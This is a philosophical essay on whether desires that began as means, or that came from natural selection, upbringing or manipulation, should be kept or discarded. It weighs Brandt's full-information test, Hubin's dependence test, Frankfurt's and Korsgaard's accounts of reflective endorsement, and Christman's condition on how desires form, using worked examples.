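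Studies of children give mixed evidence on whether reasoning widens concern. Older children tend to be more generous than younger ones, and among children of the same age, those better at taking another person's role tend to be more generous. But Singer reports that a few studies found no link between reasoning ability and level of moral thinking, or between that level and altruistic behaviour. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, whose theory Singer finds appealing, may also have rated the moral thinking of articulate people too highly. Even a reliable link wouldn't show whether reasoning or concern came first, because a child who cares about others has more reason to practise imagining how they feel.

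Paul Bloom, another psychologist, points out that babies as young as three months prefer faces of the race most familiar to them, and that this preference remains strong in older children. Yet people almost everywhere now say that racial discrimination in apartheid South Africa was wrong. Bloom thinks reasoning must have helped them overcome the early preference. Schools, laws and friendships could also explain much of the change. But Gunnar Myrdal, who studied American race relations before the civil rights movement, described something close to Singer's process. When people had to defend their racial views to others, one side or the other would appeal to principles about all human beings, because everyone already claimed to accept those principles.

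### A concern that outgrew its function

Suppose Helen gives blood twice a year. Natural selection may explain why she can feel sympathy, since sympathy led her ancestors to look after their children and friends, but it doesn't explain why her concern extends to a patient she will never meet. Parental love is different because a mother cares most about her children, whose survival explains why such love evolved.

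If Helen discarded every value that began as a means to something else, she would have to decide whether her concern for the patient began that way. If she traced it back to sympathy, she would discard it along with her concern for her sister. If she looked only at the later extension of sympathy to strangers, which may never have served reproduction, she would keep her concern for the patient but discard her concern for her sister. But she came to care about strangers by extending what she felt for people like her sister, and it's doubtful that her concern for strangers could survive without that feeling.

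Someone might object that her concern still has a function, because people like and trust those who help strangers. Donors can mention their appointments to friends, and if Frank is right, a reputation for unselfishness attracts good partners. The objector would have to show that concern for strangers depends on such benefits. If it does, people should give far less when nobody can find out, prefer causes their friends admire to causes that do more good, and lose interest in victims whom nobody around them cares about. Some people probably behave like this.

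Even then, the objector would only have explained why concern for strangers persists. To show that Helen values the patient's life as a means to her own reputation, he would have to show that she would stop giving blood if she knew nobody would ever hear of it. She might well keep giving, and her friends might admire her partly because they think she would.

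## Testing desires by present reasons and full information

If Helen would still give blood when nobody could hear of it, her desire to give doesn't now depend on concern for her reputation. One could test every desire this way, ignoring how it began and checking only whether it rests on a mistake. The simplest test is whether a desire depends on another desire and a belief about means. Richard Brandt proposed a more ambitious test, in which a desire has to persist after the person has considered the facts vividly and at length.

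### What a desire depends on now

Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, imagines a woman who has so often turned on a tap and then enjoyed a cool drink that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake. Thirst explains how she came to want this, but she wants it just as much when she isn't thirsty or knows the pipe is dry. Hubin calls a desire basic if no other desire motivates it. He stresses that this depends on how the desire relates to the person's other current desires and beliefs, so a basic desire can have any history. Turning on taps is therefore a terminal value for this woman.

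Most people's interest in taps is more like another of Hubin's examples. A friend who knows little about finance wants only to make as much money as possible on the stock market, and she plans to buy shares in Megamotors. You know that the shares are about to crash. Hubin thinks it would be perverse to tell her to buy them because *she* believes they are a good investment, since she wants advice on how to make money. Once she knows about the coming crash, she should stop wanting to buy the shares, but she has no reason to stop wanting to make money.

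This dependence test can give different results for people who seem to value the same thing. Tom's wish to visit Maya should lapse if her doctors say she will never be well enough to help him. The man who drove across the country to his old colleague's bedside no longer needs a lift to work, so he has no mistake to correct. Lena can keep her honesty and the glacier reader can keep her curiosity, but a student who reads about glaciers only because he expects an exam question should stop when he hears there won't be one. A shopper should stop wanting a banknote the government has cancelled, but a miser who loves the notes themselves may go on wanting it.

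The obvious objection is that anything passes if someone wants it for its own sake. The philosopher Richard Norman, borrowing an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, held that wanting just a saucer of mud is unintelligible unless the person can say what is desirable about it, and that a want she can't explain in this way gives her no reason to act. Hubin replies that people can't give a further reason for any basic desire, including the desire to avoid pain. Biology explains what causes nearly everyone to hate pain, but it doesn't give them a reason to hate it. This seems a fair answer to Norman, since his demand would rule out every terminal value.

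Parfit's example is harder to dismiss. He describes a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, although he will hate the agony when Tuesday comes. Parfit calls this irrational because nothing about Tuesdays makes pain matter less. Hubin answers that the man's pattern of concern is arbitrary only from some point of view, and that Parfit would have to show that reason requires people to adopt that point of view. Hubin's answer is consistent, but many people will find it easier to believe that the man is irrational than to accept Hubin's theory. Nobody can use the dependence test to criticise the man, because he has made no mistake about means.

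Other difficulties arise when a desire rests only partly on a belief. Suppose Greta swims in a cold lake every morning. Using invented numbers, she values the swim at 2 for its own sake and another 5 because she thinks it prevents colds, and getting up early is worth −4 to her. The total is 3, so she goes. If she learns that swimming doesn't prevent colds, the total falls to −2 and she stays in bed. She still wants to swim for its own sake as much as before, though her friends might conclude that she only ever swam for her health. The test should remove only the part of her desire that rested on the false belief.

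Some desires depend on a belief about what a thing is, rather than what it leads to. For example, a man might treasure a watch because he thinks his grandfather wore it, then find out that his uncle bought it at a market last year. He never valued the watch as a means to anything, yet it would make sense for him to stop treasuring it. The test therefore has to include both kinds of belief. Brandt goes further and tests a desire against every relevant fact.

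### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt called this procedure cognitive psychotherapy, though it differs from the treatments therapists call by that name. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Brandt wants only facts and logic to have an effect, so he excludes other people's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificial relaxation. Desires that would survive this process are rational, and the rest are irrational. Brandt is mainly interested in terminal values, which he calls intrinsic desires, so his test applies to the miser and the woman with the taps, while the dependence test does not.

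Brandt expected some of these desires to fade because of a theory about how people learn them, which Adrian Piper describes in the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*. On this theory, a neutral thing becomes attractive if it regularly accompanies something innately pleasant, and a pleasant thing becomes unattractive if the thought of it regularly accompanies something unpleasant. People then like or dislike similar things too, and more strongly the more similar they are.

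People can unlearn a liking for something if it starts to accompany something unpleasant or stops accompanying anything pleasant. They can also learn to discriminate, which matters most for Brandt. Suppose a dog bites a boy and he becomes afraid of all dogs. If he often reminds himself, in vivid detail, of how his neighbour's old spaniel differs from the dog that bit him, his fear of the spaniel should weaken.

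Brandt describes four kinds of faulty origin, which Piper illustrates in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*:

- False beliefs. Someone wants to become a stockbroker because he thinks his parents want him to be financially secure for life, but they care more about whether he is happy.
- Advertising or cultural bias in place of experience. Someone dislikes the idea of a low-prestige job that they might enjoy.
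- Untypical examples. Someone assumes that all dogs are apt to bite because one did.
- Severe early deprivation. Childhood poverty can produce a drive for wealth, powerlessness a drive for power, and neglect a drive for recognition.

The dependence test would handle the stockbroker, whose ambition is a means to satisfying his parents. Brandt's test looks more promising for a rich woman who wants ever more money for its own sake because she was once poor, a case the dependence test could not handle.

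### Where the test uses history

Brandt's test depends on whether a desire would survive reflection, even though he lists faulty origins. He uses a desire's history only to predict whether it will fade, and as one of the things a person may think about. Two sisters might both want to be rich because they grew up poor. If thinking about this would end the wish in only one of them, Brandt would call only her wish irrational.

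Brandt had considered a broader rule, under which a desire would be irrational if it could conceivably weaken when the person kept recalling the difference between the thing itself and the pleasant experience that first made it attractive. Piper reports that Brandt saw this would make nearly all learned desires irrational, including a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother and even the desire for one's own happiness. Brandt therefore counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated reminders *would actually* diminish it.

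Piper objects that this is no real distinction, because Brandt is talking about imagined circumstances either way. That seems too quick. A steel cup could conceivably shatter if it fell off a shelf, but it wouldn't, and a china cup would. Her practical worry is better. Without a reliable theory of how desires fade, people can't tell in advance which desires are rational and would have to wait and see.

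A desire can also improve after a bad start. In *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, Shope (1978) compares such desires to a belief that begins as prejudice and later turns out to have good evidence behind it, and he complains that Brandt ignores the parallel. A man who became a stockbroker to please his parents may love the work after ten years. His desire would probably pass Brandt's test too, but only because it would survive full information. The test has no separate place for what he has learned from doing the job.

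### Desires that would fade but needn't

Hubin thinks we shouldn't judge a desire's rationality by whether it would survive full information. Suppose a man wants tripe for dinner but would lose his appetite if he kept vividly picturing where tripe comes from. His desire is irrational by Brandt's test. Yet the tripe will taste as good as he expects, and it is hard to see why he shouldn't eat it. Or suppose a woman wants to spend her life with her partner but would stop wanting to if she knew every thought he has ever had. She will never know all of his thoughts, so the fact that knowing them would change her mind gives her no reason to leave him.

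Hubin asks whether a desire *should* fade when a person learns the facts, not whether it would. The investor's wish to buy the shares should fade because buying them won't make her money, while the man's wish for tripe would fade because he is squeamish.

Brandt tries to exclude information that merely puts people off. He counts a fact as relevant only if it doesn't affect every desire in the same way and its effect comes from its content. Hubin thinks this test is too weak. Thinking about Nazi atrocities might spoil his appetite and strengthen his desire to oppose fascism, and both effects would come from the content of the thought. By Brandt's test, the atrocities would then be relevant to whether he should want dinner.

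A related theory offers Brandt's supporters a better reply. Loeb (1995) groups Brandt's test with popular theories that define a person's good by what he would want with full information, and quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's version. Railton asks what a person would want himself to want if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information. The informed diner may be unable to face tripe and still be glad for his uninformed self to enjoy it. The informed woman could likewise want her uninformed self to stay with her partner. This handles both cases as long as the informed person can set aside his own disgust. If he can't bear the thought of anyone eating tripe, the problem returns.

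Brandt also has to explain why anyone should care whether their desires pass his test. He argues that people prefer to have rational desires and that irrational ones are likely to leave them worse off. Hubin accepts that this is true of most people but points out that their reason to care then comes from something they already want. Brandt admits that the argument doesn't work for someone who is uninterested in happiness or in avoiding inner conflict.

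### How to present the facts

Brandt defines which information is available to a person and which of it is relevant, two conditions that Velleman (1988) treats separately. But people can call the same facts to mind in different ways and in different orders. In Hubin's example, a couple who want children picture the dirty nappies, the sleepless nights and the endless squabbles, though they could also picture a child laughing on a swing.

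Hubin suspects that the order in which people consider the facts could affect which desires survive, and some invented numbers show how. Suppose the couple's desire has a strength of 6. Picturing the nappies subtracts 5, picturing the swing adds 5, and a desire that falls below 2 disappears for good. If they think of the swing first, the desire rises to 11 and then falls back to 6. If they think of the nappies first, it falls to 1 and disappears. Whether their desire is rational therefore depends on the order in which they consider the same facts.

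Brandt could require a desire to survive every order of considering the facts, though perhaps few would. He could instead require people to hold all the facts in mind at once. But in a passage Piper quotes about choosing between courses of action, he concedes that people can't hold everything adequately in mind at once. The difficulty matters least for desires like the fear of the spaniel, where nearly all the facts support the same conclusion.

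### Is a desire rational because it survives?

The opposite worry is that some desires survive too easily. Piper imagines someone who wants to drink himself into oblivion and has read in a medical journal what alcohol does to the liver. If this information has no effect on his desire, then by Brandt's definition the information isn't relevant, and the desire is rational. Sennett describes an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his family, friends and job. He also quotes Brandt's admission that a desire counts as rational if someone learned it so firmly in early life that nothing extinguishes it.

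A defender of Brandt can say that the alcoholic still has strong reasons not to drink, because he wants his family back. His desire for alcohol would then be rational, but acting on it would not. This reply helps if the alcoholic has other desires that matter more to him, but not if alcohol is the only thing he still wants.

Piper thinks the trouble comes from Brandt letting a desire qualify if it survives *for whatever reason*. He could have required it to survive because the person recognises that it is rational. But then he would have needed to explain what makes a desire rational and, as Piper notes, say much more about how people recognise this. Brandt wanted a test that didn't presuppose any values, which would explain why he didn't add this requirement.

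Piper concludes that Brandt's test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational from irrational ones. Her conclusion fits her examples well. An adult who associated condensed milk with being cared for as a baby may crave it so much that he neglects his friends, and a child whose parents punished him for playing may grow up unable to relax. Both would benefit from learning to separate things that they once experienced together. But her conclusion fits the alcoholic badly, since his desire passes the test and is clearly unhealthy. Brandt's test seems to measure only whether thinking about facts would change a desire, which is narrower than either rationality or health.

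Even when a desire responds to facts, Sennett doubts that this shows much about its nature. Drugs, rewards and psychoanalysis can also change desires, and a chemist could argue just as well that desires are essentially chemical.

### Does insight weaken a desire?

Brandt's prediction that desires with faulty origins tend to fade can be partly tested by experiment. His evidence comes from psychotherapies in which people change what they want after thinking about facts. Sennett points out that many of these therapies combine the facts with relaxation or hypnosis, perhaps because relaxed people take in information more readily. Brandt's own procedure excludes relaxation, so the success of these therapies doesn't show what the facts would do alone.

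Cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients identify and challenge harmful beliefs, looks like better evidence. *Know Thyself?* accepts that the therapy clearly works but argues that there is good reason to doubt it works the way its theory says. Researchers have generally been more successful at showing that psychotherapies help than at showing why, and comparisons between therapies have often found no clear difference in results. If treatments based on conflicting theories help about equally, a patient's recovery is weak evidence for any one theory.

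This therapy also doesn't test whether insight into a desire's *origin* weakens it. A patient who discovers that her colleagues don't despise her corrects a belief about the present, and she can do this without knowing where the belief came from. Piper doubts that a person would stop wanting wealth because he reflected on his early poverty. He might congratulate himself on how far he has come and want wealth even more, or the wish might be too deep in his character to remove. Both this view and Brandt's prediction are only plausible guesses. Researchers could test them directly by asking some people who grew up poor to reflect for several weeks on how this shaped their wish for money, asking others to reflect on something equally gloomy, and comparing how much free time each group would give up for higher pay.

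The learning theory may also be too simple. Sennett reports that the philosopher Norman Daniels worried that classical learning theory is only part of an adequate one. Many psychologists now think that animals learn how well one event predicts another, and that experiencing two things together is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning. This may help Brandt with fears, since the boy's fear of dogs probably includes an expectation that they will bite, which facts about dogs could correct. It helps him less with a liking for Christmas carols, which doesn't seem to involve a prediction that could be false.

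### The savings and the glaciers

A man may still be unable to spend his savings years after buying the house they were for. Under the dependence test, it matters why. If he fears running out of money but works out that he has three times what he will need, his wish to keep all of it should shrink. If he simply loves having money, he has made no mistake about means, and the wish can stay.

Under Brandt's test, the saver would vividly imagine the holidays his wife has given up, the years he has left and the nephew who will inherit the money. His reluctance to spend is irrational if he would then want to spend some of it, even if he loved the money for its own sake, and rational if he would be as reluctant as ever. A strict filter by origin would remove his love of money either way, because he began saving as a means to a house.

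The same filter would remove the glacier reader's curiosity, because natural selection favoured it. She can keep it under the dependence test because she doesn't read for the sake of anything else. It would probably survive Brandt's test too, and learning about her ancestors or her geography course might even interest her. But suppose thinking vividly enough about how fast the glaciers are melting would make her too sad to go on reading. Brandt would then have to call her curiosity irrational, although she would have made no mistake about glaciers or about what she wanted from the books. Hubin's distinction between "would" and "should" explains why she can keep her curiosity.

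The man with the savings might love his money for its own sake, still love it after considering the facts as vividly as possible, and yet wish he were more generous. That wish would not affect the result of either test.

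## Keeping the values a person endorses on reflection

The saver's wish to be more generous is a desire about his other desires. Reflective endorsement, unlike Brandt's test, makes that wish decisive. On this proposal, people should keep a desire, however they acquired it, if they approve of it after careful thought with full information. The saver should then try to care less about his money, because he disapproves of his reluctance to spend it. The glacier reader can keep her curiosity, since she is glad to have it.

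### Desires about desires

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals because they can want to have different desires. He described three drug addicts. The first craves the drug but wants to act on his desire to stay clean. The second craves it and is happy to. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. According to course notes from Pomona College, the first addict lacks free will on Frankfurt's account because his will isn't the one he wants, and the wanton lacks it because he doesn't want any particular will. Scanlon explains that the happy addict lacks free will too, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on only by coincidence. But he still acts freely and is responsible for taking the drug.

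Frankfurt's account doesn't depend on how a craving began. Two men might both have started smoking to impress older boys. If one now hates his craving and the other approves of his, only the first has a reason, on this account, to fight it.

It isn't obvious why a desire about desires should have the final say. The saver could side with his love of money and try to get rid of his wish to be generous, which he may have only because his sister called him mean. Scanlon reports that Frankfurt later asked which of these attitudes a person identifies with wholeheartedly. This is a better question, because the saver might identify fully with his wish to be generous and only partly with his love of money. But if he remains torn for the rest of his life, the proposal gives him no answer.

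Examining one's desires also has a drawback. Frankfurt (2005) says that noticing our feelings lets us approve or disapprove of them but makes it harder to be spontaneous. A woman who keeps asking herself at dinner whether she approves of enjoying her friends' company will probably enjoy it less.

### Hume on the origin of morality

David Hume thought that moral approval comes from sympathy, which makes other people's happiness and pain affect us. In the last section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he claims that learning this should strengthen people's attachment to morality. When they judge their moral sense by its own standards, he says, they find "nothing but what is great and good in its rise and origin".

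Justice is a harder case for Hume because he regards its rules as a human invention. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard explains in *The Sources of Normativity* (1992) that, on Hume's account, people first followed these rules out of self-interest, so they themselves saw justice as a means. Hume thinks they now approve of it because it benefits the public, whose good they care about through sympathy. To the worry that people might abandon justice as they abandon other inventions, he replies that it serves an enormous and permanent interest that no other invention could serve.

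Someone today would trace sympathy further back, to natural selection, which worked through the early deaths of countless animals. It is hard to call that process good, but people can approve of a desire without approving of everything that led to it. A nurse who learned patience while caring for her dying mother can be glad of it and still wish her mother had never been ill.

Some origins weaken people's commitment to a value. The eighteenth-century writer Bernard Mandeville suggested ironically that politicians invented virtue to control people. Korsgaard thinks this could reasonably explain how moral practices arose, but that people who believed it would no longer feel bound by them. Hume also described justice as beginning as a means, but in his account it served the people who followed it, rather than politicians who were using them. People who reject virtue as Mandeville describes it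 are probably objecting to being used.

### Whether a desire is a reason

Korsgaard's own theory starts from people's ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether it is really a reason to act. On her view, a desire gives someone a reason if they endorse it after examining it. *Reflective endorsement* (Korsgaard 2010) opens with a passage from Nietzsche, who asks how people came to make judgements of good and evil and what those judgements are worth. Someone could fully answer the first question and still have to work out the second. In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Thomas Nagel makes a related point about Korsgaard's theory. People can't decide whether to be mortal, though they may have to decide how to feel about it. Similarly, the glacier reader can't change where her curiosity came from, but she can decide whether to act on it.

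Korsgaard uses the example of a lawyer to show how an explanation can change someone's mind. The lawyer's client has died and left his money to medical research, but she finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who would spend it on beer and comic books. She could secretly destroy the later will. She would disapprove of herself if she did, but she has read Hume and believes she disapproves of injustice only because unjust acts *usually* do harm, and this one would do good. Korsgaard thinks the lawyer's disapproval would almost certainly weaken, and that she would cure herself of it if she could.

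The lawyer may be reasoning too quickly. She might have come to hate injustice because it usually does harm, but now hate it for something other than that harm. If she also thinks that a dead client's wishes deserve respect, she still has a reason to produce the will. If she really cares only about usefulness, her disapproval should weaken, but because of what she values now, not because of how the disapproval began. Korsgaard adds that the lawyer could go on to ask why usefulness should move her, and that nothing in Hume's theory tells her where to stop asking.

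Korsgaard thinks people who reflect on their values stop at a conception of themselves under which they value their lives. She calls this a practical identity. Someone may be a friend, a psychiatrist and a member of a religion, and each of these identities gives her reasons to act. A psychiatrist who reveals a patient's secrets might say afterwards that she can't live with herself.

### Friends and rivals

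Marek has gone to football matches with the same six friends for twenty years. He would lend any of them his savings. He also hates the rival club's supporters so much that he was pleased to hear that one had been badly hurt in a fall.

Both feelings could have the same origin. If DeScioli and Kurzban are right that people need friends partly to win conflicts, selection would have favoured loyalty to allies, and it may have favoured hostility to the other side for the same reason. This is speculative, but if it's true, anyone who filters values by origin has to treat the two alike, and Marek would have to give up his friends to get rid of his hatred.

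When he thinks it over, he has little trouble telling them apart. He is glad that he cares about his friends and hopes his son will have friends like them. He is ashamed of having been pleased about the fall. He hates to see anyone in pain, and he knows that if the injured man had grown up two streets away, the two of them might have been sitting together. Some of his hostility depends on a belief that rival supporters start all the fights, which he could check. He doesn't have to reject the whole rivalry, and may want to keep singing rude songs about the other club but stop wishing its supporters harm.

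Korsgaard's theory can support the same distinction, but only with an extra step. Following Kant, she holds that people must act on principles they could will as laws. She separates this from the moral law, which requires principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together. They could presumably all agree to stand by their friends, but rival supporters would hardly agree to a principle that allowed Marek to hurt them. Korsgaard accepts, however, that having to act on a law doesn't settle whom that law should cover. Someone might think of himself above all as a member of an ethnic group and adopt a law that covers only that group. To be bound by the moral law, he also has to see himself as a member of a community of all rational beings.

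So a man could reflect as carefully as Marek and keep his hatred. Reflection would probably change many such people, since hatred often depends on false beliefs, but it might not change them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) makes the similar point that a person can govern himself without being able to tell right from wrong. Other people can still condemn this man and stop him from hurting anyone. The filter would remove his hatred, but also Marek's friendships.

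Marek might also find that his two feelings are hard to separate in practice. If he and his friends mostly talk about how much they hate the other club, they may drift apart when he stops joining in. He would then have to decide how much each feeling matters to him. Disapproving of his hatred also won't make it disappear. People don't always do what they conclude they should, so Korsgaard borrows Butler's distinction between power and authority. Marek may briefly feel pleased at the next accident, but he needn't treat that pleasure as a reason for anything.

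### Repairing a ship at sea

Marek judges his hostility by his sympathy and his sense of fairness, which also came from natural selection and his upbringing. One could object that he is using some suspect attitudes to approve of other attitudes.

Francis Hutcheson, an older contemporary of Hume, discussed a similar worry. People approve of a moral sense that favours kindness and would deplore one that favoured malice, but they seem to be using their own moral sense to judge itself. Hutcheson replied that people can judge a moral sense only by using the moral sense, their concern for others or their self-interest, and that they can't set all of these aside and still ask what is good.

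The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared knowledge to a ship that sailors have to rebuild on the open sea. They can replace any plank, but they need other planks to stand on while they do it. Marek can likewise question his sympathy while relying on his sense of fairness, and question his sense of fairness later.

Endorsement on reflection is less reassuring if all of a person's values are bad, because the person uses those same values to judge them. Someone who valued only cruelty could examine his cruelty and approve of it. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) points out that people with almost any values could approve of the process that gave them those values. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well look back on the brainwashing as the moment she understood what mattered.

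Self-approval is therefore weak evidence when a mind has only one value. It is a more demanding test for someone like Marek, who cares about several things that can conflict. His hostility failed that test. The circularity is still a problem for realists about value, but not for Marek if, as Street argues, values need no independent standing. He only has to decide which of his desires to live by, and he can't do that without using some of them. Someone who filters desires by origin is in the same position, since they rely on their own disapproval of desires that began as means.

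### Desires that someone else implanted

As Cyr explains, a popular objection to Frankfurt's account is that manipulated people could satisfy it. If brainwashers convinced someone that a terrible crime was the best thing to do, he might want to commit it and also want to act on that desire.

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines two equally talented philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann loves philosophy above everything else and works extremely long hours, while Beth has other priorities. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he hires brainwashers to secretly replace her values with Ann's. Beth wakes up wanting to do philosophy all day, and she thoroughly approves of this desire.

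In another of Mele's cases, Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he sometimes felt guilty about his cruelty, but he deliberately hardened himself until he had no mercy left. Manipulators give his values to Sally, one of the kindest people alive, for a single day, and she kills a neighbour. That day she approves of killing as fully as Chuck does. Mele thinks Chuck is responsible for his killings but Sally isn't responsible for hers. If Mele is right, responsibility depends partly on how people came to have their values.

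It is a separate question whether Beth should keep her new values if she finds out what the dean did. She may think he has given her the best thing in her life, but the old Beth would have been horrified. Under a test based only on her present attitudes, the old Beth's horror can't count against the new values.

In 1991, John Christman responded by adding a condition about how the desire formed. A desire is a person's own only if she didn't resist the way it formed, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Her judgement about this must also be free of distorting influences. Beth's new desire fails because her earlier self would have resisted the brainwashing, which also produced her current approval.

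Christman's condition makes a desire's history relevant again, but it concerns how the desire formed, not whether it began as a means. Lena would hardly object to having learned honesty through praise, and Allport's student may be grateful that his college made him take the course. A desire could also fail the condition without ever having been a means. If a blow to the head gave someone a craving for gambling, he might hate how he got it.

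Christman's original condition seems too strict for someone who loves the piano because a cruel father forced her to practise. She would have resisted if she could, but she may now love music more than anything else. Christman later changed the condition to ask whether a person would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on how it formed. Under this version, the pianist can condemn what her father did and still keep her love of music.

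The condition is harder to apply to children. A girl who grows up in a cult may approve of her upbringing because it taught her to. To discount her approval, Christman has to say which influences distort judgement, but every upbringing shapes the standards a child later uses to judge it. It seems reasonable to ask whether her parents let her read other books and meet outsiders, and whether they punished her for asking questions. Many upbringings will be only partly restrictive. Mele's brainwashers are easier to condemn because they bypassed Beth's ability to assess and change her values, whereas a small child has little of that ability yet.

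### When reflection can end in different places

Even without a manipulator, a person's reflection could lead to more than one set of values. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no false claims or logical mistakes. Suppose a kind woman learns that it would change her too. Whether or not she reads it, she'll be glad of her choice. She can't know what she would endorse on full reflection until she decides whether full reflection includes reading the novel.

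The order in which people learn things may also matter, as it did for Hubin's couple who wanted children. Someone who befriends libertarians before reading the Stoics may end up with different values from someone who reads the Stoics first, even if both eventually read the same books and make the same friends.

Carlsmith considers three ways to settle which kind of reflection counts, and finds problems with each:

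- One could look for a procedure that is best for everybody, such as giving people full information. But a mind that could hold that much would have to be vastly larger than a human one, and it might want things its former self couldn't understand. Carlsmith imagines such a version of himself recommending a world of intricate machines that isn't even conscious, when he would rather create one full of happy puppies.
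- One could use the procedure a person already favours. But people can be torn about this too, and it leaves no way for their choice of procedure to be mistaken.
- One could use the procedure they would favour after ideal reflection. That requires knowing what ideal reflection is, which was the question.

Carlsmith thinks most reasonable ways of reflecting might lead a person to much the same values, and that even partial agreement among them would be useful. For example, hardly any version of him ends up torturing cats. Probably hardly any version of Marek would end up being pleased when a rival gets hurt, so he can try to stop feeling that way without first deciding which version of himself is ideal.

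One could also treat following a reflection procedure as a bet on convergence. If all good procedures would lead to the same values, a person who ignores them misses something important, and if they wouldn't, she seems to lose nothing by following one. One of Carlsmith's readers replied that people with firm values do have something to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of convergence is 30 per cent, and that following the procedure is worth 10 if the procedures converge. If she has no firm values to lose, the bet is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. If she would give up something worth 5 whenever they don't converge, the bet is worth 3 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, and she should keep her current values.

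Carlsmith concludes that people can't settle everything by predicting what an ideal version of themselves would want. They can treat that version as an adviser, but they still have to decide whether to listen, and by deciding they partly create their values. This fits the woman with the novel, though it may be hard to say what would make her choice a good one. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, describes a dilemma about such changes. If a person's new values continue her old ones, it's doubtful that she has created anything. If they don't, it's hard to see how her old self could be responsible for them.

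### A person who disapproves of means

Suppose Karim, who decided to discard every desire that began as a means, understands the difference between a desire's history and what it depends on now. He still can't respect a desire once he knows it began as a means, even if natural selection or his parents were responsible, and long reflection doesn't change how he feels. By his own standard, he should give up nearly everything he cares about.

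A milder version of Karim's attitude is common. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Betty is passionate about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice. This is sensible if she wants to support causes for their merits, and she can support this one again if she finds that it has some. Karim applies the attitude to everything and doesn't accept a desire even if he later finds merit in it.

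His standard may have begun as a means too. Perhaps he adopted it at seventeen to resist his parents, who were pushing him to study medicine. If so, by that standard, he should discard the standard itself, and what he keeps depends on the order in which he examines his values. If he examines the standard first, he gives it up and has no reason to discard anything else. If he leaves it until last, he loses everything else and then the standard as well. He could exempt it, but he would need a reason, as he did for exempting pleasure. If the standard began by accident, he can keep it without inconsistency.

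He may also change his mind when he sees what he would lose. Carlsmith points out that people can reject a method of reflection *because* it would make them give up something they love. If Karim is appalled when he imagines no longer caring whether his wife is alive, he doesn't hold his standard wholeheartedly, and he could give it up and keep his love for her.

But Karim might not be appalled. Reflective endorsement protects people's values only if they don't disapprove of values that began as means, and most people probably don't. If Karim disapproves of them, and still does after considering everything, the proposal implies that he should discard them. His wife could beg him to reconsider, but that would move him only if he cared about her, and caring about her is one of the desires he has decided to discard.
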